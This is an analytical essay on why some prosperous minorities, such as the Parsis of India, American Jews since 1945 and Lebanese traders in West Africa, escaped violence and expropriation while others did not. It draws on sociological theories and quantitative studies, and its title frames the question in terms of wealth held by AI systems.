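# Prosperous minorities that stayed secure, and whether wealth held by AI systems could be

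## Which prosperous minorities count as secure, and how common are they?

A prosperous minority is a small ethnic or religious group whose average wealth or income is well above the majority's. Examples include Jews in medieval Europe, Armenians in the Ottoman Empire, Chinese in Southeast Asia and Indians in East Africa, each of whom suffered massacre, robbery or expulsion at some point. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, the economist Thomas Sowell adds the Ibos of northern Nigeria and the Marwaris, Indian traders who settled in Burma. He observes that the insults used against such groups, such as "clannish", "parasites" and "bloodsuckers", are nearly the same from one country to the next.

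Some minorities have stayed secure despite having the same trades and reputation as persecuted ones. People have called the Parsis, Zoroastrians whose ancestors left Persia for India, "the Jews of India", and Lebanese traders "the Jews of West Africa". Yet the Parsis have kept their lives and property for generations, as have Jews in the United States since 1945 and, with more interruptions, Lebanese merchants in West Africa. Understanding what protected these groups would also help in judging whether people would leave wealth alone if AI systems held it.

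### Why Bonacich and Chua expected hostility

A middleman minority is a minority concentrated in trade, credit and brokerage between other groups, like the rent collector who stands between landlord and tenant. In *A Theory of Middleman Minorities*, the sociologist Bonacich (1973) traced the hostility such groups meet to their origins as sojourners, people who mean to go home one day. Because they expect to leave, they save hard, choose work that does not tie up capital, and lend to and hire one another. Their firms run on long hours and low pay. In San Francisco in 1909, employees of Japanese laundries worked 60 to 72 hours a week, against 49 in white-owned ones. Customers resent the prices, rival firms cannot match the costs, and unions find their demands undercut. All of them resent the minority's solidarity, which looks like disloyalty. Bonacich held that these are real conflicts of interest,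 and she dismissed scapegoating (a government's deflection of popular anger from itself to a minority) as a surface impression. She explained even expulsions as an escalation by governments that cannot dislodge a well-organised group with licences and quotas.

Amy Chua, a law professor at Yale, proposed a different explanation. She used the term market-dominant minority for a group that controls a large share of a country's private economy. Her first example in *Vengeful majorities* (2003), a Prospect magazine essay, is the Chinese of the Philippines, who make up 1 per cent of the population and control about 60 per cent of the private economy. She argued that free markets make such a group richer while elections give power to the poor majority, whose resentment politicians exploit to win votes. The backlash may be against markets, as when Robert Mugabe encouraged the seizure of white-owned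 farms in Zimbabwe. It may be against democracy, when the minority relies on a friendly autocrat for protection. Or it may be against the minority itself, as in Indonesia in 1998, where mobs looted Chinese shops for three days around the fall of the dictator Suharto and some 2,000 people died. Chua limited her claim to countries with both widespread poverty and a market-dominant minority.

The two definitions cover different groups. Bonacich's list of middleman minorities includes Jews, Parsis and the "Syrians" of West Africa, a term that then included the Lebanese. Chua counts the Lebanese of West Africa as market-dominant, but she finds no such minority in India at the national level. In a 2003 C-SPAN interview about her book *World on Fire*, she said the same of the United States, mentioning Jews by name. Her theory therefore never predicted trouble for Parsis or American Jews, and their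 safety is not evidence against it. Of the three groups, only the Lebanese directly test her theory.

Bonacich's theory does cover all three, but it also holds that the middleman form disappears when members of the group marry out, join other people's organisations and take jobs with outsiders. Chua noticed something similar in Thailand, where she thought the Chinese had assimilated and intermarried more than anywhere else in Southeast Asia. But Bonacich traces the danger to the group staying apart, while Chua traces it to the arrival of elections in a poor country with open markets.

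### What counts as security

A workable test covers four things: whether the group has suffered mass violence, whether a state or a mob has taken its property without fair compensation (expropriation), whether a government has expelled it, and whether the law shuts it out of citizenship, land or trades that are open to others. A group counts as secure if it has gone a long time without violence, expropriation or expulsion. Legal exclusion is a measure of exposure, because a group can live under unfair laws for decades without losing property or lives. Lesser discrimination, such as a club refusing to admit members of the group, should be recorded separately.

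The test includes legal exclusion because governments that carry out mass expulsions now tend to target foreigners and expel citizens along with them. The political scientist Meghan Garrity defines a mass expulsion as a government policy that removes an ethnic group without individual legal review and without a right of return. Garrity (2023), in *Why Do Mass Expulsions Still Happen?*, found only 12 episodes since 1950 that targeted citizens alone. Citizenship therefore gives some protection, but it did not protect Ugandan Asians in 1972. As Garrity recounts in Good Authority (2022), President Idi Amin gave the country's Asians ninety days to leave, at first naming only those with foreign citizenship and later adding the nearly 20,000 who were Ugandan citizens. They could take $120 each.

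The test is hard to apply to some cases. Chua opens her essay with the murder of her aunt in Manila by a chauffeur whom the police never caught, and writes that Filipinos kidnap or murder hundreds of ethnic Chinese every year. None of these crimes is a pogrom, and no decree ordered them. Crimes like these should still count against a group's security if they steadily fall on that group and the police ignore them, but not if they are ordinary crimes that target people for being rich. Telling the two apart takes evidence about motive and policing that is often missing.

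Fifty years is a reasonable minimum record for counting a prosperous minority as secure. That is about two generations, so it includes people who inherited their wealth as well as those who made it. Any such cutoff is partly arbitrary.

### Luck and selection

A minority can easily go fifty years without persecution by luck. In *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, Anderson, Johnson and Koyama assembled 1,366 persecutions of Jews in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800, and put a city's baseline risk at about 2 per cent in any five-year period. They calculate that a city had a 0.817 chance of going fifty years without a persecution. If each period is independent of the last, the chance of a century without one was about two in three, and it fell below half only after some 170 years. Most towns where Jews lived in medieval Europe would therefore have looked secure in most lifetimes,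 although few people would call the Jews of that period secure.

A community spread over many towns provides more evidence than a community in one, but less than the number of towns suggests, because bad years tend to come everywhere at once. Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence*, studied pogroms, or mob attacks on Jews, between 1800 and 1927 in the Pale of Settlement, the part of the Russian Empire where Jews were allowed to live. They divided the map into half-degree squares and found that the average square had a 0.5 per cent chance of a pogrom in a given year, but the vast majority of pogroms came in three waves, when severe crop failures coincided with political turmoil such as an assassination, a lost war or a revolution. The famine of 1891, the empire's worst, fell in a politically stable period and caused no ethnic violence. A Jewish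 grain dealer in 1880, a year before the first wave began, would have looked back on eighty years with few pogroms.

The length of a minority's record matters less than what happened during it. A minority that has come through an economic slump and a collapse of government at the same time has shown that it can survive both, which it could not have shown in a century of good harvests and stable government. Fifty years with at least one such double shock are therefore much stronger evidence of security than fifty years without.

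Picking cases by how they ended creates a different problem. Someone who studied only the survivors might credit their thrift, schooling or tight family firms, but Sowell describes the same habits among the Armenians and the overseas Chinese, whom mobs attacked anyway. Studying only the victims would leave out the communities that nobody attacked, which would make it seem that trading wealth almost always leads to violence against the group that holds it.

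The remedy is to compare cases where violence or expulsion occurred with cases where it did not. Horowitz, in *The Deadly Ethnic Riot*, examined about 150 riots in some fifty countries alongside fifty control cases. Garrity (2022), in *Disorderly And Inhumane*, used four paired comparisons of governments that had similar reasons to expel a group but did not all do so. She concluded that the outcome depended on alliances, on whether a homeland state supported the target group, and on the international community. A study of expelled groups alone could not have shown this, because it would have included no government that held back.

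### How often rich minorities come to harm

Ethnic groups that could fight each other rarely do. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin made this point in 1996, criticizing earlier research for drawing many of its cases from places where violence had already broken out.

A group that faces a 1 per cent risk of disaster each year has a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster in a century. Governments as a whole carry out mass expulsions at roughly that rate. Garrity counted 139 mass expulsions between 1900 and 2020, which drove out more than 30 million people. The average over the last fifty years of that period was 1.56 a year, and with somewhat under 200 states in the world, that is roughly one a year for every hundred governments. Democracies carried out 17 per cent of the 139 expulsions. Many of the people expelled were poor, among them Haitians in the Dominican Republic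 and Rohingya in Myanmar, so this rate does not give the risk to rich minorities. Garrity says scholars have neglected expulsions aimed at economic threats.

The best attempt to test Chua's thesis with numbers is *World on Fire?* (Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin, 2007), which followed 107 countries from 1984 to 2003. It identifies market-dominant minorities using Minorities at Risk, a data set whose coders compare a minority's economic position with the majority's on income, property, higher education, and presence in commerce, the professions and official posts. The scale runs from −2 (very advantaged) to +4 (very disadvantaged). A country counted as having a market-dominant minority if at least one group scored below zero, which gave 37 countries with such a minority and 118 without. Chua's own book counts many more, 53 countries out of 98, and the two sources classify only 66 of those 98 the same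 way. Part of the gap comes from Latin America, where Chua counts light-skinned elites whom the data set mostly does not treat as a minority.

Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin then asked whether violence within a country rose as it became more democratic and more open to the world economy, and whether a market-dominant minority changed the answer. Worldwide, they found no sign of Chua's effect. Democracy and globalisation had no significant link to violence in countries with such a minority. In countries without one, greater democracy went with more violence when globalisation was high, which is close to the reverse of what she predicted. In sub-Saharan Africa, however, democracy went with more violence in countries with a market-dominant minority, especially when globalisation was high, and with less violence in countries without one. The published version, *Democracy, globalization and ethnic violence*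 (2013), also found support for Chua's prediction in Africa but not worldwide.

That result is weaker evidence about the minorities themselves than it seems. The measure of violence multiplies two country ratings, one for ethnic tension and one for internal conflict, and neither rating identifies the victims. A civil war in Sierra Leone would raise the score whether or not anyone attacked a Lebanese shop. The sample is also selective. Minorities at Risk includes only groups that face systematic treatment different from others', good or bad, or that mobilise politically, and only if they number at least 100,000 or make up 1 per cent of the population. The Parsis are too few to qualify. The data set is likely to miss small, rich, quiet communities that nobody bothers, so it cannot show how common secure minorities are.

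Bramoullé and Morault (2021), in *Violence against Rich Ethnic Minorities*, address the question more directly because they look at conflict involving the minority. Using the same data set, they classed 34 of 71 non-democracies with at least one minority as having a rich one. The rich minority was culturally integrated in 10 of those countries and unintegrated in 24. Between 1990 and 2004, minorities spent more years in communal conflict where they were rich, and more still where they were rich and unintegrated. Attacks on the state were less common in countries with a rich minority, which fits the scapegoating model that Bramoullé and Morault propose.

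The figure compares simple averages without adjusting for poverty, war or region, and by the paper's own account some of the differences are not statistically significant. The coders also don't always know who started a fight; the minority is often the target but sometimes the aggressor. The figure is useful as a hint that integration matters, but ten countries are too few to support a strong conclusion.

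Nobody seems to have counted the secure prosperous minorities, and Bramoullé and Morault say that systematic data on rich minorities are lacking. The evidence supports only looser conclusions, that in most years most of these groups live unharmed, that their risk is concentrated in crises, and that in Africa at least it may rise with elections. Nobody knows whether half of these groups get through a century intact, or one in five.

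### Three cases and five explanations

The Parsis, American Jews and the Lebanese of West Africa are useful to compare because they lived in such different countries. India was poor for most of the period but had elections and working courts. The United States was rich and stable. Many West African states were poor and lacked dependable courts, and several went through coups and civil wars. A protection that all three groups had therefore deserves more credit for their security than one that only American Jews had. The Lebanese are the one group of the three whose security is doubtful. Sowell lists Sierra Leone among the places where mobs turned on them, and Bramoullé and Morault mention beatings and murders in Ivory Coast in 2011.

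There are five competing explanations for why a prosperous minority stayed secure. The rule of law, meaning general laws that independent courts apply to the government as well as to private persons, may have protected the minority's property. Political integration may have protected the minority instead, through citizenship, the vote, public office and friends in government. Economic growth may have given the majority less reason to take the minority's wealth. Small size may have helped, if people don't feel threatened by a group too small to swing an election. Or the minority may have been hard to replace because it supplied something its neighbours needed and could not easily provide for themselves, as the economist Saumitra Jha has argued for Muslim traders in the ports of South Asia.

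Three groups chosen because they largely survived cannot show on their own why some prosperous minorities stay secure, so each explanation must also be tested against groups that fell. Uganda's Asians were few, and they dominated retail trade and the skilled professions, but Amin still expelled them, so being small in number and hard to replace was not enough to protect them. Indonesia's economy had grown fast for two decades before the riots of 1998, which suggests that a record of growth is not enough either.

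## How secure have the Parsis been in India?

The Parsis are Indian followers of Zoroastrianism, the state religion of Persia before the Arab conquest of the seventh century. Their ancestors crossed the sea to Gujarat, on India's west coast, where the Parsis farmed and traded for centuries before many of them moved to Bombay under British rule. In Bombay they became one of the richest communities in India. Crowds attacked them in 1851, 1857, 1874 and 1921, despite their reputation for unbroken peace with their neighbours. Nothing comparable has happened to them in India since.

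### Arrival in Gujarat

Most of the Parsis' account of their arrival in India comes from the *Qissa-i Sanjan*, a Persian poem written down in 1600 from oral tradition. In the poem, refugees from Muslim persecution survive a storm at sea and land in the territory of a Hindu king, Jadi Rana. He lets them stay if they speak the local language, give up their weapons, dress their women in the local style and hold their weddings in the evening. In oral tradition, the priests also promise to be like sugar in a full cup of milk, sweetening it without making it overflow.

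This is largely legend. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Parsi Communities i. Early History* gives scholars' dates for the migration from 716 to 936, and finds it plausible that later Parsis invented the king's conditions to explain customs they already had. In its simpler account, Zoroastrians settled on the coast some time in the first millennium, perhaps in several groups, at harbours that Iranian traders already knew. A Muslim conquest later forced them to hide their most sacred fire. Parsis also remember a twelfth-century massacre at the town of Variav, though the story has several versions. Life became safer under the Mughal emperors, who ruled Gujarat from 1573, and some Parsis served as village heads and tax officers.

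### From brokers to mill owners

The European trading companies gave the Parsis their chance at large fortunes. At Surat, then the main port of western India, Parsi brokers bought cloth and dealt with local officials for the companies. In 1736 a Parsi shipwright, Lowji Wadia, moved from Surat to the East India Company's new dockyard in Bombay, and his family built ships there for well over a century, including warships for the Royal Navy. Other Parsis went into the China trade. Jamsetjee Jejeebhoy grew rich by shipping cotton and opium to Canton, and in 1857 he became the first Indian baronet. Another Parsi, Cowasji Davar, founded Bombay's first cotton mill in 1854. Jamsetji Tata also began in cotton, and the family business he started later went into steel.

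Other Indians admired and copied the Parsis. In a doctoral dissertation on the Parsis of colonial Bombay, Simin Patel (2015) describes how elite and middle-class families across India took up Parsi saris, coats and shoes in the later nineteenth century. Mohandas Gandhi, who came from a Hindu trading caste, once dressed his wife and children in the Parsi style because people considered the Parsis the most civilised Indians. So the Parsis had not only money but also prestige, which many middleman minorities have lacked.

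India's census counted about 85,000 Parsis in 1881, about 102,000 in 1921 and about 115,000 at the peak in 1941, but only 57,264 in 2011, or roughly one Indian in 21,000. The 2011 figure leaves out Pakistan, where a few thousand more lived. No newer official count exists yet because India is still carrying out its next census (Hindustan Times, *MHA plans Census 2027 tableau for Republic Day parade*, 2026).

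The Parsis' wealth is most visible in their richest families. Live History India's *Parsis' Origin Story* lists the Tatas, Godrejs and Wadias among Bombay's first families, and large Indian companies still carry all three names. A more recent Parsi fortune comes from the vaccine maker Serum Institute. It is harder to establish how rich the average Parsi household is today. Some Parsis have long been poor, and by the early twentieth century the community was building special housing for them in Bombay. More recently, Parsis in Hong Kong paid for two housing colonies in the Gujarati town of Navsari, according to Times Higher Education's *Loyal exiles rooted in rich traditions*. Most Parsis therefore live less well than the famous fortunes suggest, though the community as a whole clearly remains prosperous.

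### The riots of 1851, 1857 and 1874

Both nineteenth-century riots in Bombay began with something a Parsi had published about the Prophet Muhammad. In October 1851 a Gujarati paper with a Parsi editor printed a portrait of him so badly made that he seemed blind in one eye. Someone stuck it on the door of the city's main mosque on a Friday, and men leaving prayers attacked Parsis with clubs. The lawyer A. G. Noorani, writing in Frontline, quotes a contemporary who said the disorder lasted more than a month. Simin Patel counts one death and fewer than twenty serious injuries. The next year the editor apologised, and leading Parsis and Muslims drove through the streets together in a public show of friendship, with an English official in each carriage.

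The riot at Bharuch, an old port in Gujarat, was smaller but deadlier for the Parsis. In May 1857, the month the great revolt against the British began, some Muslims accused a Parsi named Bejonji Bharucha of desecrating a mosque. About 200 people gathered at a shrine, and the police could not contain them. According to the community newspaper Parsi Times, the mob lynched Bejonji, dragged his body through the lanes and killed the head priest of a fire temple. Troops from nearby towns restored order.

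The 1874 riots began over Rustomji Jalbhoy's Gujarati collection of lives of the prophets, which he had drawn from European writers. On Friday 13 February crowds left the same Bombay mosque, sacked Parsi houses, desecrated two fire temples and put out the sacred fires. On the second day armed Parsis attacked Muslims too, including a coachman delivering a gift for his Parsi employer. The worst fighting came on the third day, when Parsis and a Muslim funeral party clashed beside a burial ground. Each side accused the other of throwing the first stone. The riots left seven people dead and over fifty badly hurt, and about 32,000 rupees' worth of property was destroyed or stolen.

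British protection was slow to arrive. Parsis had warned the police of an attack, but the police commissioner, Frank Souter, was more worried about disorder at the coming Muslim festival of Muharram. On the second day, a Parsi delegation asked the governor for soldiers, but he thought the trouble too minor to need them. He later suggested that Parsis learn to defend themselves as special constables. Troops came only after the third day. More than 8,000 Parsis then signed a petition asking London for an inquiry.

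In 1832 Parsis themselves went on strike and rioted because the British were killing the city's stray dogs, which Parsis customarily fed every day. The crowd threw a dead goose into the chief justice's carriage, but nobody died.

### The Prince of Wales riots of 1921

The violence of 1921 had a different cause. Gandhi was now leading the Non-Cooperation Movement, in which the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, urged Indians to boycott British courts, schools and goods. He had allied it with the Khilafat movement, whose Muslim supporters wanted to preserve the Ottoman sultan's position as caliph. The Congress called a *hartal*, a general shutdown of shops and work, for 17 November, when the Prince of Wales was due to land in Bombay. Most of the city observed it, but the Parsi Punchayet, the trust that manages the community's affairs, sent a delegation to read the prince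 a welcome address, and Parsi schoolgirls danced for him.

Dinyar Patel's *Beyond Hindu–Muslim unity* (2018) gives the fullest account of what followed. From eight in the morning, supporters of the strike stopped trams and ordered off the passengers, who were mainly Parsis, Europeans and Anglo-Indians. At half past ten Gandhi lit a bonfire of foreign cloth near a cotton mill, and soon afterwards striking millworkers were burning trams and cars. Crowds stoned people coming home from the ceremony and tore the saris of Parsi women. Parsi clothing, which other Indians had once copied, made its wearers easy to identify. Later that day rioters moved into the mainly Parsi district of Grant Road.

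On 18 November more millworkers joined in, and crowds attacked at least three fire temples. Parsis and Anglo-Indians struck back at anyone wearing *khadi*, the homespun cloth of Gandhi's followers, and some Parsis patrolled in cars with guns. By 20 November about 500 Parsis with bamboo sticks were guarding one temple and harassing Hindus and Muslims who walked past. Parsi followers of Gandhi had enemies on both sides, and other Parsis severely beat one of them, Burjorji Bharucha. An anonymous Parsi woman wrote to Gandhi that three men in Khilafat caps had offered her and two companions a lift to safety, then taken them to a house and raped them.

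At least 58 people died, among them two Parsis, three Europeans, an American and five police officers. Patel doesn't say how many of the rest were Hindu and how many Muslim, though presumably these two groups made up most of them. The Parsis were the main target but only a small share of the dead, and one likely reason is that they had weapons. Bombay had 360 licensed Parsi gun owners that year and 425 Hindu ones, although Hindus vastly outnumbered Parsis. The Parsis mostly lost property, and they filed 132 of the 159 compensation claims, including 14 of the 19 largest. Accounts of all four riots, from 1851 to 1921, add up to between five and eight known Parsi deaths.

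Several grievances united Hindus and Muslims against the Parsis. The most obvious was that many Parsis had openly defied the strike, and nationalists already suspected the community of siding with the British. Another was the Parsis' part in the liquor trade. They owned toddy-palm groves in Gujarat and many of Bombay's taverns, while Gandhi wanted prohibition and had warned Parsi liquor dealers that June that they were injuring their community and country. Rioters damaged 135 of the city's roughly 600 licensed drink shops. Millworkers also had their own grievances. The conflict did not come from an old religious quarrel, and Gandhi had remarked in June that he had never known a Hindu–Parsi riot. Bonacich's theory of middleman minorities fits fairly well, because much of the anger was at a solidarity that looked like disloyalty. Her theory would also predict resentment of Parsi prices, but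 Patel does not mention any.

Gandhi was horrified. Early on 19 November he began a fast, his first to stop communal rioting, and he ended it on the 22nd, once the city was quiet. He blamed himself as well as his followers. At first he excused much of the Parsi violence, saying that a tiny community had been provoked, but days later he conceded that Parsis and Christians had gone too far. He now argued that the majority owed small minorities more than a promise of inclusion and had to protect them even when they opposed the national movement. He expanded his slogan of "Hindu–Muslim unity" to "Hindu–Muslim–Sikh–Parsi–Christian–Jew unity". He also halted the picketing of liquor shops in Bombay, set up a committee with Parsi leaders to compensate victims, and made local Congress and Khilafat offices responsible for Parsis' safety.

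Patel thinks this diplomacy worked. Many Parsis refused to sign a petition thanking the British for their protection, and within a generation or two the community had largely forgotten the riots. The evidence is mixed, as Patel partly grants. Dhunjishaw Dalal, an admirer of Gandhi, concluded that Parsis had no safety from Hindus, Muslims or one another. By the end of 1922 the number of licensed Parsi gun owners in Bombay had risen from 360 to 691, more than in any other community, which suggests that many Parsis were not reassured.

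### What Parsis feared from majority rule

For many Parsis, the riots confirmed a fear they had voiced all year. At public meetings in 1921, speakers predicted that Hindus and Muslims would appoint their own men to every post and that "Parsis would be nowhere". One speaker compared the numbers, 230 million Hindus and 70 million Muslims to 80,000 Parsis, and concluded that the Parsis would suffer between them. The journalist Naoroji Dumasia said that British rule had sheltered them. Liberals as well as loyalists were worried. Many of the Parsis who had helped to lead the early Congress also disliked Gandhi's mass politics and his mixing of politics with religion.

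The Parsis also had economic fears. Many worked in government offices, law, finance, or firms that depended on government contracts, and they stood to lose from a long boycott of the British.

Some of the economic fears came true. The Bombay Prohibition Act of 1949 outlawed most drinking, which hurt the liquor trade that many Parsi families lived by, and Gujarat is still officially dry. The government nationalised the Tatas' airline in 1953. Neither law was aimed at Parsis, since prohibition applied to every publican and the airline law to every airline. After independence in 1947, many Parsis left for Britain and smaller numbers for North America. The Pluralism Project attributes this to declining opportunities at home and the search for work and education.

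The fears of mob violence and exclusion did not come true. Patel calls 1921 the last time Parsis took part as a body in communal fighting. That was 105 years ago, and Indian governments have ruled for 79 of those years. No government has expelled the Parsis or singled out their property, and the law does not shut them out of citizenship, land or trades. The worst modern riots in their own city, in 1992 and 1993, killed about 900 people, but the fighting was between Hindus and Muslims. Judged by violence, expropriation, expulsion and legal exclusion, the Parsis of independent India are clearly secure.

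It is less clear how much this record proves, because a quiet century can be luck, and the Parsis' concentration in one city makes luck harder to rule out. Bombay has also not gone through an economic slump and a collapse of government at the same time since 1947, which would be the hardest test of the Parsis' security. India has had droughts, inflation and, from 1975 to 1977, a suspension of civil liberties, but its state kept working throughout.

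### Why there are so few Parsis left

The fall in the Parsi population has little to do with danger. Patel attributes it largely to Parsis marrying late or not at all. Families are also small, and some young Parsis emigrate. The population grew for twenty years after the 1921 riots and has halved during the most peaceful period the community has had in modern India, which is the opposite of what we would expect if attacks had driven the decline.

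The community's own rules make it smaller. By custom, a Parsi man who marries an outsider can usually raise his children as Parsis, but many priests and trustees refuse to accept the children of a Parsi woman who marries out. An opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, *Can the great decline of the Parsis be stemmed?* (2026), argues that any bias should favour mothers, because they do more of the upbringing. It also calls extinction "perhaps now guaranteed", whether the community opens up or stays closed.

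The Indian government evidently does not regard this rich minority as a threat, since it is trying to slow the decline in its numbers. Its Jiyo Parsi ("Live, Parsi") scheme pays for fertility treatment and helps with family care. The minister for minority affairs told parliament in August 2026 that the scheme had cost 374 million rupees and that there had been 534 births since 2014–15 (IANS, *534 births since 2014-15 reflect success of Jiyo Parsi scheme*, 2026). That is around 45 births a year, too few to reverse the decline.

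### The Parsis of Zanzibar

Parsis elsewhere have been less fortunate. They began settling in Zanzibar, an island sultanate off East Africa, in about 1845. *East Africa iii. Baluchi and Parsi Communities* (Topan, 1996) describes how they did well there as traders, lawyers and doctors. Their number grew from 26 in 1884 to 215 in 1945. In January 1964, a month after independence from Britain, revolutionaries overthrew the sultan and his mainly Arab government and attacked the Arab and Indian minorities. Unofficial estimates put the dead at up to 20,000.

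No records show any Parsi among them. According to Scroll.in's *A brief history of how Parsis flourished in Zanzibar*, which draws on the historian John Hinnells, prominent Parsis who had supported the party that took power asked the new president, Abeid Karume, to protect the community, and he is believed to have done so. Most Parsis left anyway and lost their houses and land.

In *Life in Zanzibar before and after the Revolution from the Kanga Family* (2013), Hoshie Kanga recalls that when he was a young customs officer, his superiors lined up the staff, read out a list of names and dismissed those on it without compensation. All of them were Asian. He left for London that May. The new government confiscated the house of a Parsi family who ran a large general store, and the house later became a hotel. Kanga's sister left secretly in 1967, at seventeen, because the family had heard that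 men in power planned to force Persian and Indian girls into marriage. Hinnells wrote that nobody hindered the Parsis who left, but Kanga's parents still felt they had to leave in secret in 1983. The rules may have changed between the revolution and 1983, and one family's memories are not enough to establish whether Parsis could leave freely.

The seizures continued after the killing stopped. *Property Confiscation in the Zanzibar Revolution* (Joireman and Verne, 2025) maps the confiscation orders the government published between 1964 and 1987. It finds that officials took town houses and farmland on both main islands, from South Asian as well as Omani owners, for reasons that included local politics and private grudges.

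Zanzibar's Parsis had the same religion and respect for education as those in Bombay. They were an even smaller group, and some had friends in the new government. These friendships may have saved their lives, but not their property. The Parsis' habits and reputation alone therefore cannot explain their security in India.

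## How secure have Jews in the United States been since 1945?

About 7.5 million Jews live in the United States, roughly 2.3 per cent of the population, according to a Pew Research Center estimate reported by Israel Hayom (2021). On average they are among the richest and best-educated Americans. No American government since 1945 has expelled them, seized their property or barred them from citizenship. But private attackers have bombed synagogues and killed worshippers, and many American Jews say the country is becoming less safe for them.

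### Barriers and hostility before 1945

Many of the barriers that Jews faced in 1945 were fairly new. In *American Jewry in the Light of Middleman Minority Theories*, the anthropologist Zenner dates them to the years after 1870. Jews had entered local political elites in several places by then, but afterward fewer won visible offices, social clubs began to turn away the sons of their own Jewish members, and large corporations kept Jews out of management.

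Universities also began to restrict Jews in the 1920s. By 1925 more than a quarter of Harvard's first-year students were Jewish, so Harvard began to weigh "character" as well as marks, and the Jewish share fell to around 15 per cent. Yale, Columbia and many medical schools set their own limits. Jews seeking academic posts could often find them only in certain fields at certain universities. In many suburbs, property deeds contained restrictive covenants, which forbade owners to sell to black buyers and often to Jews.

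Public hostility towards Jews grew during the Depression and the war. According to Gallup, the Catholic priest Charles Coughlin accused all Jews of being communists in broadcasts that reached millions. In a 1939 poll of more than 5,000 people, reprinted in Facing History & Ourselves' *American Public Opinion Data*, only 39 per cent agreed that Jews had the same standing as anyone else and deserved the same treatment. *An American Holocaust*, a Jerusalem Post blog series, reports that the share who thought Jews had too much power rose from 41 per cent before the war to 58 per cent by 1945. The Jerusalem Post also quotes a 1945 survey in which 23 per cent said they would vote for a congressional candidate who declared himself against the Jews.

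People sounded less hostile when the question did not mention Jews. JTA's *Considerable Prejudice Against Jews in America Disclosed by National Poll* (1945) reported that when the pollster Elmo Roper asked in 1943 whether any group might harm the country unless curbed, 14 per cent named Jews, second only to the 16 per cent who named black Americans. JTA's *Growth of Anti-Semitism in U.S. Halted* describes another Roper survey, which used two such questions and classed only 8.8 per cent of Americans as antisemites. The exact percentages are uncertain because pollsters of the time filled quotas instead of drawing random samples, and Welch, in *American Opinion Toward Jews During the Nazi Era*, had to reweight several of these surveys to match the population. Even on the lowest figures, millions of Americans regarded Jews as a danger.

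### How the barriers fell

Measured by legal exclusion, American Jews were not fully secure when the war ended. Courts still upheld private covenants that closed whole neighbourhoods to them. Barriers in housing and hiring were the first to weaken. New York banned discrimination in employment in 1945, and the Supreme Court stopped courts from enforcing racial covenants in 1948. Owners could still privately refuse to sell to Jews until Congress outlawed that in 1968.

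Elite colleges changed more slowly. At Yale the Jewish share of undergraduates stayed near a tenth until the early 1960s. The University of Chicago appointed a Jewish president, Edward Levi, in 1968, and Princeton appointed one in 1988. Large companies hired Jews as scientists and engineers soon after the war and later as managers. Zenner mentions that people with obviously Jewish names had come to lead DuPont and Bendix; Irving Shapiro took over DuPont in 1974. College quotas and club bans had largely gone by the time the survey researcher Tom Smith reviewed the evidence in *What Do Americans Think About Jews?* (1991).

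Jews also rose in politics. None sat in the Senate in 1945, but Herbert Lehman of New York won a seat in 1949. Henry Kissinger, a refugee from Nazi Germany, became secretary of state in 1973. Joseph Lieberman was the Democratic candidate for vice-president in 2000. Between 2010 and 2020, three of the nine Supreme Court justices were Jewish.

Pew's most recent large survey, from 2023–24, shows that Jews in the United States are far ahead of the average American in income and education. Smith, Cooperman and colleagues found in *Age, race, education and other demographic traits of U.S. religious groups* (2025) that Jews and Hindus tend to have the highest household incomes of the religious groups surveyed. Roughly half or more of the adults in each group report at least $100,000 a year, against about three in ten Catholics and mainline Protestants. According to Tevington's *Which U.S. religious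 groups are most highly educated?* (2026), 65 per cent of Jews have a university degree, compared with 35 per cent of all adults. Only Hindus have a higher share, at 70 per cent. Smith and colleagues also found that about 98 per cent of Jewish adults are citizens and about three-quarters are registered voters. The share of adults who give Judaism as their religion has barely changed, from 1.7 per cent in 2007 to 1.9 per cent in 2014 and 1.7 per cent in 2023–24, according to The Jewish Chronicle (2025). The margin of error for the survey's Jewish figures is about five points, much too small to explain the gaps in income and education.

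Pew Research Center's *Economics and well-being among U.S. Jews*, based on an earlier survey from 2019–20, found that 23 per cent of Jews reported household incomes of at least $200,000, compared with 4 per cent of all adults. One in ten Jews had less than $30,000, and about a quarter had struggled in the past year to pay for housing, food, medical care or other bills. Only 8 per cent of employed Jews worked in wholesale or retail trade and 9 per cent in finance, while 15 per cent worked in education and 12 per cent in health care. American Jews are still a prosperous minority, but on these figures they are no longer a middleman minority, a change that Bonacich's theory allows for.

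Her theory fitted them poorly even earlier, because few were sojourners. Zenner points out that Jewish immigrants came to stay and returned to their countries of origin less often than Italians did.

### Why hostility fell

Historians agree that antisemitism declined after the war but weigh the causes differently. Leonard Dinnerstein's *Antisemitism in America* (1994), the standard history, dates the start of the decline to the first postwar years. It credits several causes, including Jewish war service and revulsion at Nazism, which linked open hatred of Jews with the enemy. About 550,000 Jews served in the American forces, and Deborah Dash Moore's *GI Jews* (2004) describes how the military treated Judaism as one of three American faiths, beside Protestantism and Catholicism.

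Karen Brodkin's *How Jews Became White Folks* (1998) stresses government aid. Federal benefits sent veterans to college, and federally backed mortgages helped them buy houses in the new suburbs. Jews received this help on much the same terms as other whites, but most black veterans did not. On her account, Jews came to count as fully white by joining the white middle class. Stuart Svonkin's *Jews Against Prejudice* (1997) follows the Jewish organisations that campaigned with black and Christian allies against all racial and religious discrimination.

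The timing of the change helps somewhat in choosing between these accounts. In polls that Charles Stember collected in *Jews in the Mind of America* (1966), the share of Americans who had heard someone criticise Jews in the past six months fell from 64 per cent in 1946 to 24 per cent in 1950. Four years is too short for suburban life to have had much effect, and the civil-rights coalition won its main victories in the 1960s. The speed of the drop suggests causes closer to the war, perhaps including the end of wartime strain. But people may have stopped voicing prejudice before they gave it up. The share who believed Jews had too much power took longer to fall, from 58 per cent in 1945 to 17 per cent in 1962, so suburbs and colleges had time to contribute.

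Revulsion at Nazism cannot be the whole explanation. *American Public Opinion and the Holocaust* reports that in November 1938, two weeks after the Kristallnacht pogrom in Germany, 94 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they disapproved of the Nazis' treatment of Jews. Yet hostility to Jews in the United States kept rising for years. News of the death camps may have affected people more deeply than news of a pogrom, but any effect on hostility was delayed, since anti-Jewish talk peaked in 1946, a year after newsreels of the camps reached American cinemas.

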